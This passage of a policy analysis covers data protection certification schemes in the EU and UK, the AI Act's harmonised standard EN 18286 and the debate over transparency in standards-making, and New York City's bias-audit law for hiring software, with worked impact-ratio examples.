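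The most important gap for certifying algorithms was fairness. BDO had detailed criteria for transparency but none for fairness, and the EDPB asked for specific, auditable ones. Under the draft, an employer might have had its CV scoring certified without showing the auditor how the scores treated women or older applicants. The German requirements also contain little on fairness. The entry for it in their table of data protection principles only refers the reader to the chapter on lawful processing.

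Data protection criteria also leave out much of what the AI Act means by accuracy. The GDPR's accuracy principle concerns whether personal data are correct and up to date. Hiring software could store every applicant's CV without error and still reject most of the qualified applicants.

The EDPB now lists BDO's scheme in its register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*. In 2026 the register held fourteen sets of criteria from ten owners. Nine were national and five were European seals, including three versions of Europrivacy. Most of the schemes are general, the others cover areas such as cloud services or the work of processors, and none is specifically for algorithms.

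### The five approved schemes in the UK

The ICO has approved five schemes, all for particular sectors or kinds of service.

| What the scheme covers | Owner | ICO approval | Accredited certification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance products | Age Check Certification Scheme | 13 July 2021 | AVID Certification Services |
| Online services under the Children's Code | Age Check Certification Scheme | 13 July 2021 | AVID Certification Services |
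| Wiping and disposal of IT equipment | ADISA | 19 July 2021 | ADISA |
| Training and qualifications | APM Group | 1 December 2022 | None |
| Client files of legal service providers | 224Protect | 1 February 2024 | ADISA |

The most recent approval was for the *Legal Services Operational Privacy Certification Scheme (LOCS)*, in February 2024. The ICO notes under *Provision of Training and Qualifications Services* that UKAS has not accredited anyone to issue certificates for the training scheme, so no organisation can get one yet.

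Age assurance products, which estimate or verify a person's age, come closest to an algorithmic system. The *Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS)* tests whether they work and includes data protection criteria for the organisations that operate or use them. The scheme covers one narrow task, so its owner could write tests that would make no sense for a CV scorer. An auditor can check an estimated age against a birth certificate, but has no equivalent document for identifying the best applicant.

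All five approvals are under review. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, changed the UK GDPR, and the ICO says in its *Certification schemes register* that the approvals remain valid but may change. ADISA has already revised its criteria, presumably to fit the new law, and released version 4.0 of its *ICT Asset Recovery Standard 8.0 Part 2* (2026) on 12 March 2026. The accreditation schedule that UKAS (2026) issued on 23 July still listed the older versions. The scheme owner, the ICO and UKAS must each act on a change in the law before a certification body can audit against it under its accreditation, and they work at different speeds.

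### ForHumanity's submissions

ForHumanity wrote a *UK GDPR* scheme that would have covered CV scoring, because it applies to any processing of personal data and expressly includes algorithmic and autonomous systems. An organisation must set up committees for algorithmic risk, ethics and children's data, which report to the chief executive. The scheme excludes any system whose operators cannot stop it from processing data or make it delete personal data on request. That condition could be hard to meet for software that learns, because deleting an applicant's CV from a database does not remove what a model has learned from it.

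ForHumanity submitted the scheme to the ICO, and in mid-2026 its website still listed it as "in progress", at version 2.6. A second ForHumanity scheme, the *Children's Code*, covers online services that children are likely to use. Work on it began in March 2021, and more than five years later it was at version 1.6 and "waiting for approval by ICO". The ICO has not approved either scheme. Approval of the children's scheme alone would not have been enough, because ForHumanity awards that certificate only to organisations that hold its UK GDPR certificate.

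Neither organisation seems to have publicly explained the delay. ForHumanity's status lines are undated, so the applications may be dormant rather than being actively assessed. The ICO's tests suggest possible reasons for the delay.

Competition is most likely to affect ForHumanity's children's scheme. The ICO approved the *Age Appropriate Design Certification Scheme (AADCS)*, which covers the same code, only four months after ForHumanity started work. A later applicant has to show what it adds. The AADCS's owner still advertises it, in ACCS's *ICO approved certification criteria for the Children's Code*, as the only approved certification for the code.

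The general scheme had no such rival, but it was far broader than anything the ICO has approved. The ICO accepts general schemes in principle if they are detailed enough to make a certificate meaningful. ForHumanity's emphasis on committees may also have counted against the scheme. The ICO wants criteria that address the processing itself, and they must work for a business with five employees as well as for a bank. ForHumanity lets small firms name one officer instead of forming committees, which partly meets that objection.

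Money may have mattered too. ADISA issues certificates under its own standard, so it can hope to recover the cost of three years of work from the firms it audits. ForHumanity relies on volunteers and leaves the auditing to others. It would need certification bodies and volunteer companies to spend time on a trial before anyone knew whether the ICO would approve the scheme.

Auditors can still use ForHumanity's criteria, but a certificate based on them has no standing under Article 42. The ICO says that unapproved certificates may have some value but do not give the same assurance that processing complies with the law. No scheme currently offers British employers an ICO-approved certificate for CV scoring.

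### Why so few organisations seek a certificate

There seems to be no public total of the certificates organisations hold. Article 42 requires regulators to keep a register of schemes, not of certificates, and in the UK each certification body publishes its own list of clients. Europrivacy's owner wrote in *Happy New Year 2026* (2026) that certification bodies had delivered "many more" certificates in 2025, but gave no number. The law firm ECIJA, which sells advice on certification, wrote in *Certifying compliance with the GDPR is already a reality* (2026) that GDPR certification had received little attention in the ten years since the EU adopted the regulation.

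People in the trade blame the regulator. *Petitioning the ICO*, a petition started in February 2024 by somebody in the asset-recovery business, complains that scheme owners have to explain and promote the schemes themselves, and that certified firms have to teach their customers what the certificate means. It calls on the ICO to make certification compulsory wherever a scheme exists. It attracted nine signatures, so it had little support even within the industry.

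Regulators have since done more to promote certification. The EDPB's *GDPR certification* (2026), a factsheet from August, tells organisations that a certificate will build trust, make compliance easier and help them show due diligence if there is a complaint or breach. This may increase uptake a little. *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms* (2019), a study of Articles 42 and 43, counted endorsement among the factors in uptake, along with economic considerations and quality. But the study appeared before the ICO had approved any scheme, so it could not include evidence of how organisations would respond to one.

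The economic explanation is more convincing. A company pays the certification body, usually by the day, opens its data processing to inspection, and must report any personal data breach to that body. It also takes on requirements that the ICO may hold against it if it ignores them. In return it gets a certificate that leaves its legal duties unchanged but may reduce a fine. Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security management standard. That certificate covers only a management system, but customers who are satisfied with it will not ask for another.

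Most British companies could not get an approved certificate even if they wanted one, because no scheme covers what they do. More publicity would not change that, and others may be discouraged from writing new schemes by how long ADISA needed to get approval and how long ForHumanity has waited for it.

Compulsory certification would create demand at once, but Article 42 makes certification voluntary, so the ICO cannot impose it unless Parliament changes the law.

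## How a European standard gains legal force under the AI Act

Data protection certification is voluntary, but the AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk systems. For example, a provider must show that its CV-screening software meets the Act's requirements before selling it in the EU. These requirements are often general, such as Article 15's "appropriate level of accuracy", so the EU relies on harmonised standards for the detail. Private standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and a standard gains legal force when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

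The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, when it began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to complete the procedure for the AI Act.

### The request and the committee

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission sent them its request for standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman, who later investigated the process (Anjinho, 2025). Legislators were still negotiating the Act at the time, and in 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that fits the final text. The Commission wants standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

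Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. The working group responsible for EN 18286 is convened by someone from Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms. The Commission found the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable because its concept of risk and its objectives differ from the Act's.

The European Commission described its role in the standards work in a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and write none of the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Its criteria include whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. The officials found problems with the drafts'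 level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how the drafts fitted together.

The checklist also calls for requirements on the product rather than on the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A quality management standard can hardly meet that rule, and the draft of EN 18286 has a clause on competence and another on resources. The Commission presumably relaxed the rule, since Article 17 of the Act itself regulates how a provider organises its work.

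### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and EN 18286 sets out what this involves. The October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, uses "quality" to mean compliance with every requirement that the AI Act places on providers, whereas most companies understand quality management as a way of satisfying customers.

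To follow the draft, the CV company would first identify which legal requirements apply to its software and write a strategy for meeting them. Its managers would then adopt a quality policy, assign responsibilities and make sure staff are competent. Further clauses cover design, testing, data management, suppliers, updates and monitoring after sale. The company would also need procedures for reporting serious incidents and correcting its own failures to follow the rules.

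A provider can add these requirements to a quality management system it already has. Medical device makers, for example, usually follow another quality standard, ISO 13485, and need not set up a second system. Small firms can scale their arrangements to their size, as long as they keep the rigour and level of protection that the law requires.

The draft explicitly covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. An annex describes how to consult affected people about their rights. For the CV company, these people could be job applicants. But the annex is "informative", which in a standard means it is guidance that companies need not follow.

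EN 18286 consists of process criteria, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that "this standard changes everything." ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped write the standard, claims in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it means stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI. That will be true if good procedures produce better software, but the standard cannot guarantee that they will.

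### Enquiry, vote and citation

CEN-CENELEC opened the draft of EN 18286 to public enquiry in October 2025, when anyone could read it and comment through a national standards body. After an enquiry, the national bodies, which are the members of CEN and CENELEC, normally hold a formal vote. That vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology law, dates the adoption to 12 July.

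Companies could now follow EN 18286, but doing so had no legal effect until the Commission assessed and cited it. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, nearly three years and five months after the first request.

The European Parliament or a member state may object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

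### What the presumption of conformity gives a provider

If a provider complies with a cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and according to the Commission it shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a national authority doubts that the CV company manages its software properly. If the company follows EN 18286, the authority has to show that the company's arrangements still break the law. If the company doesn't follow the standard, it has to argue that its arrangements satisfy the text of Article 17. It is free to do so, because harmonised standards are voluntary.

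The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act. EN 18286 gives the CV company no presumption that its software meets the accuracy requirement in Article 15. To show that it does, the company would need to apply the separate standard on accuracy or provide its own evidence.

The Act's presumption may be legally uncertain even for Article 17, which covers quality management. The European Commission's 2025 request described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can give the presumption for Article 17 too, since it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose, but a court might one day have to settle the point.

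### When a provider may assess itself

Article 43 gives providers two ways to demonstrate conformity. Under internal control, the provider verifies its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the software as the documentation describes. Under the other route, a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a member state) examines the quality management system and the documentation. If satisfied, it issues certificates and then audits the provider periodically. Under both routes, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

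| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses listed in the Act's Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and lifts | Whoever the other law prescribes |

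The CV company therefore assesses itself, whether or not it follows a standard. It could pay a certification body to check it against EN 18286, but the Act does not require this. An employer who sees the CE marking on CV software relies on the company's own judgement that it complies. The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the software.

Standards matter more for biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces. The provider can avoid a notified body only if standards exist for the Act's requirements on the system itself, including its accuracy and human oversight. EN 18286 is not enough because it covers the provider's organisation. Once the Commission cites the remaining standards, more biometric software could reach the market without any outsider examining it first, so it is particularly important that those standards contain tests a provider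 could fail.

### Late standards and postponed duties

Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. JTC 21 was not going to finish the standards in time. In October 2025, when EN 18286 was only reaching public enquiry, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures to publish the standards by the end of 2026.

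The package had two main parts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. Second, if the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote and address any comments from the enquiry in its next version.

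CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said that it had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and other interests and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. But an enquiry is less useful to the public if comments cannot change the text that gains legal force. A consumer group might point out a serious flaw in a draft, but the national bodies could approve it anyway, and companies would rely on the flawed version until it was revised. EN 18286 seems to have avoided this problem because members did vote on it, but later standards may not avoid it.

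JTC 21 sent its draft on risk management, prEN 18228, to enquiry in May 2026. The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in preparation that spring. EN 18286 appears to be the only standard the Commission has cited for the Act so far, which leaves nine of the ten areas without a cited standard.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not fit the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was worried about the delay but had no plans to use this power. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

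The Commission says it relies on standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. Without them, it would also have had to make the hard choices itself, such as how accurate CV software must be.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. That was nine days before the first of the old deadlines.

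The preamble to the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives late standards as one reason why complying had become a heavier burden than expected. Another was that member states were late in setting up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. Standards were therefore a major cause of the delay, but not the only one.

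The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. That would have given companies on the committee a reason to work slowly, because each month of delay would have postponed their own obligations. Fixed dates remove that incentive, though there is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies dominate the writing of the AI standards. It found that 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21 came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

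In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent the committee's experts a questionnaire about their backgrounds. The Commission cites a different figure from the results, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

The two sides therefore claim opposite majorities. The surveys may differ partly because a self-employed consultant could count as independent in one and as a consultancy in the other. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because the results are on a platform closed to the public, and the list of members there gives only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission has no official statistics of its own.

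A head count would be a rough guide to influence, because large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, while civil society groups depend on grants. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000, for work on standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

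Some of them nevertheless hold important positions. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. In The European Files, the standards bodies say they work by consensus and give academics, industry, smaller firms and representatives of society a voice. The Commission considers companies' central role reasonable because the work needs technical experts and companies are the main users of the standards.

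That is a good argument for having companies in the room. It doesn't explain why the public should not know which companies they are.

### Private bodies and fundamental rights

The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, including job applicants' right not to suffer discrimination. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, an academic article on the Act, points out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards and CE marking to attest compliance with such rights. A committee that sets the maximum gap between the bars of a cot makes a technical decision with a fairly obvious aim, but the Ombudsman observed in her letter opening the inquiry that CEN and CENELEC would also have to make "broader discretionary choices" for the AI Act.

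Critics such as Corporate Europe Observatory argue that elected legislators should make those choices. In *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), the group contrasts AI with the subjects of earlier standards, such as machine safety and the chemicals in toys. The Commission replies that it compares every standard with the law before citing it, and that the Parliament and member states can object afterwards.

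Those safeguards would probably catch a standard that contradicted the Act. They help less where the Act sets no requirement, because officials then have nothing to check the standard against. For example, the Act does not specify how much the selection rates of men and women may differ before CV software becomes unacceptable.

JTC 21 could leave the limit to each provider, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to do for accuracy. This would meet the objection that a private committee is making political decisions, but only by having each provider make them. If companies on a committee shouldn't decide what counts as fair treatment of job applicants, it is hard to see why the company selling the software should. Legislators could instead set minimum thresholds for the most sensitive uses in the law, or the Commission could set them in common specifications.

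### Two court rulings on standards as law

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ruled twice on the legal status of harmonised standards. In the 2016 case, the Irish builder James Elliott Construction was in dispute with the supplier of crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The sale depended on a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's duty to subject the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring".

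If standards are law, people need to be able to read them. But national standards bodies and resellers charge for copies, and the sales help to finance the standards system. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish transparency group, asked the Commission for several harmonised standards, including ones on toy safety. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that it had to disclose them because the public interest in free access to the law overrode the reasons for refusing.

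The ruling concerned access through the Commission and did not oblige the standards bodies to publish for free. CEN-CENELEC told the Ombudsman that its rules on copyright and sale continue to apply, subject to the judgment. Since its citation in October, EN 18286 has fallen within the Commission's description of what it must disclose, yet iTeh Standards lists it for sale. A small CV company could ask the Commission for a copy but might wait some time. Corporate Europe Observatory requested the committee's minutes and the experts' affiliations in May 2025, and the Commission took until late August to reply that it held no such documents.

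### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to disclose who the experts work for and which clients the consultants represent, and to publish the minutes and working documents. It argued that the process for making rules with legal effect should be as open as the one for the Commission's own expert groups.

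The European Commission (2025) had already turned down a milder version of this request in January 2025. It told the group that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes and member lists widely, and that anyone interested could apply to join through a national standards body. When Anjinho opened her inquiry that September, the Commission first responded publicly that it was not responsible for how the standards are drafted, as MLex reported in *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards*.

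In its more careful reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that the James Elliott ruling makes it responsible for monitoring the work and checking the result, while the standards bodies remain responsible for the technical content. But it argued that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts or minutes, because a standard is not law until it is cited. It also argued that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

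Anjinho replied in April, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. She seems right. The Commission's position is also awkward for courts. Experts make the important choices before citation, when their discussions are secret, so a court interpreting EN 18286 may lack the kind of published negotiating record it could consult for an ordinary EU law.

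The Commission's objection to the rules for expert groups is stronger. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, but publishing employers' names would exclude nobody. The Commission also said that the effect of disclosure on CEN-CENELEC's business model would need to be assessed, though it seems very unlikely that knowing who wrote EN 18286 would stop a company from buying it. CEN-CENELEC's reply described its confidentiality rule for working documents and cited the public enquiry, a website and ETUC's newsletter as evidence of openness.

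Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed their work meaningfully, and was trying to increase the role of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised the request for more openness.

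The Ombudswoman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, but it could act on them without changing the AI Act. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC already requires them to report every six months on how they have included smaller firms and civil society. A future request could also require them to publish the experts' affiliations.

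## New York City's bias audit of hiring tools

New York City chose how to measure bias in hiring software itself, whereas the EU's AI Act largely leaves it to standards bodies and providers to choose how to measure a system's performance. The city's 2021 law on hiring and promotion tools, Local Law 144, requires employers to get a bias audit every year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the exact calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Employers have had to comply since 5 July 2023.

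### Who needs an audit, and from whom

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates. An employer needs an audit only if it does one of the following:

- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's decision

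Employment agencies have the same duties as employers. Vendors of hiring tools, such as CV-screening software, have none, though their New York customers would probably ask them to arrange an audit. A vendor may pool applicant data from several employers and give it to one auditor. An employer can rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rule disqualifies anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, during the audit, has a job with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule does not require auditors to be accredited.

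An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. The employer must post a summary of the audit results in the careers section of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

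### Selection rate, scoring rate and impact ratio

If the software decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

> Selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied
>
> Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

In the earlier example, the CV software put forward 40% of the men and 30% of the women. Suppose 200 men and 150 women had applied.

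| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.75 |

The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women.

Some software only gives each applicant a score. In that case the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median. If 110 of the 200 men and 65 of the 150 women scored above it, their scoring rates would be 55% and about 43%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.79.

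For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months. They call the median an unrealistic cut-off because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio based on interviews is 0.25.

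The rule specifies the calculations but leaves much of the audit open. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors must still decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The data may even leave out particular periods, as long as the published results disclose this.

### The four-fifths rule and the missing pass mark

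The impact ratio comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under their four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that benchmark. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, has called the benchmark "merely a rule of thumb".

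The ratio does not show whether the gap could be due to chance, but a two-proportion test can help assess this. The software selected 125 of the 350 applicants, or 35.7%. If it selected men and women at the same underlying rate, the difference between their observed rates would have a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points. The actual gap of 10 points is 1.93 times that (z = 1.93). A gap at least that big would arise by chance about 5.3% of the time (p = 0.053), slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

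With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but p would fall to about 0.006. A very large employer could have the opposite result. If it had 20,000 applicants of each sex and selected 40% of the men and 38% of the women for interview, the ratio would be 0.95, which is above four-fifths. But the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 4.1), and 400 fewer women than men would get an interview.

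The impact ratio measures the size of a disparity, and a significance test measures the strength of the evidence for it, so an auditor should report both. The city requires only the ratio. Its rule uses the phrase "statistically significant bias audit" in describing how much data an auditor needs, but does not define it.

The city does not require a minimum impact ratio. In one of the rule's own examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Ten of the fourteen groups, which combine sex with race or ethnicity, have ratios below 0.8, and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer with these results could post them and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144. Applicants could still sue under federal or city discrimination law.

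Some auditors give their own verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, and they found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### What the calculation leaves out

The required calculation covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Software could reject every applicant over fifty, or everyone with a gap in their CV because of illness, and still have perfect ratios. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes the omission of age, disability and pregnancy partly to industry lobbying while the city was writing the rules.

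The ratio also does not measure whether the software can identify people who would do the job well. A program that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group. Software with equal selection rates can still fail other measures of fairness, which a later section discusses.

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes sense for small groups, where a single selection can change the ratio considerably. In the rule's example of a CV-screening tool, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But because the limit is a percentage, in a pool of 50,000 applicants an auditor could also omit the ratio for a group of 900, which is large enough to measure well. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so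 a reader could calculate the ratio.

A more common problem is that many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the calculation and reports their number. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83% of audits, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing demographic data could change the impact ratios. Suppose another 50 people applied to the employer in the table without stating their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 200, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.56. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.19. Across the published audits that reported how much data was missing, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge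 that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, which can be artificial, and 16% of the published reports relied on it. In some of these audits, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, so the resulting ratios contained no information about the software. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built a tool to automate these audits for the audit firm Eticas. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they also list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the law's problems.

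### Why a missing audit proves little

In the law's first months, few employers posted audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for them as an applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The study confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

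The students found no audit from the other 373 employers, but those employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use hiring software at all, and others may have posted an audit that the students missed. Some may not have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have decided not to publish an unfavourable result. Others may have concluded that the law does not cover how they use their software.

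Suppose two employers buy the same CV software and combine its score with work experience and a written test. One gives the score 40% of the weight and the other two criteria 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weighs all three equally, so it doesn't need one. An applicant cannot see the weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many others are required to.

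When Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the study, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its software.

Most of the employers in the study came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent to applicants afterwards. The study also took place only about four months after the duties began. But Gerchick and colleagues, who kept searching until November 2024, still found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue.

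Employers may also be hiding bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report in which two groups had impact ratios below 0.8.

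Results were less favourable in the larger sample, where Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings are compatible because a single report can contain dozens of ratios, but the second shows that some employers do publish unfavourable figures.

An employer with a low ratio still has a reason not to post its audit, since the audit could become evidence in a discrimination case. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. That is not certain, since the EEOC's first settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, was for $365,000. A fine of any size does little to deter employers if the city is unlikely to impose it.

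### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a report on the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

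The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the difference shows that a precise formula achieves little unless the regulator checks the audits carefully, not that the rules are unclear.

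Both reviews probably missed the worst offenders. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. A company that used hiring software but published no audit could not have been on those lists.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because it had looked at 32 companies, all of which had published something. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of an eleventh. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

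The department refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has that power. The department can at least read employers' websites without waiting for a complaint, as it did in its own review.

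### What the law has achieved, and what changed in 2026

The law has led some employers to reconsider their software. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that avoided them even though the city was not enforcing the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. It is less clear that applicants benefit, because the recruiters who replace the software may be more biased, and the city does not require anyone to audit them.

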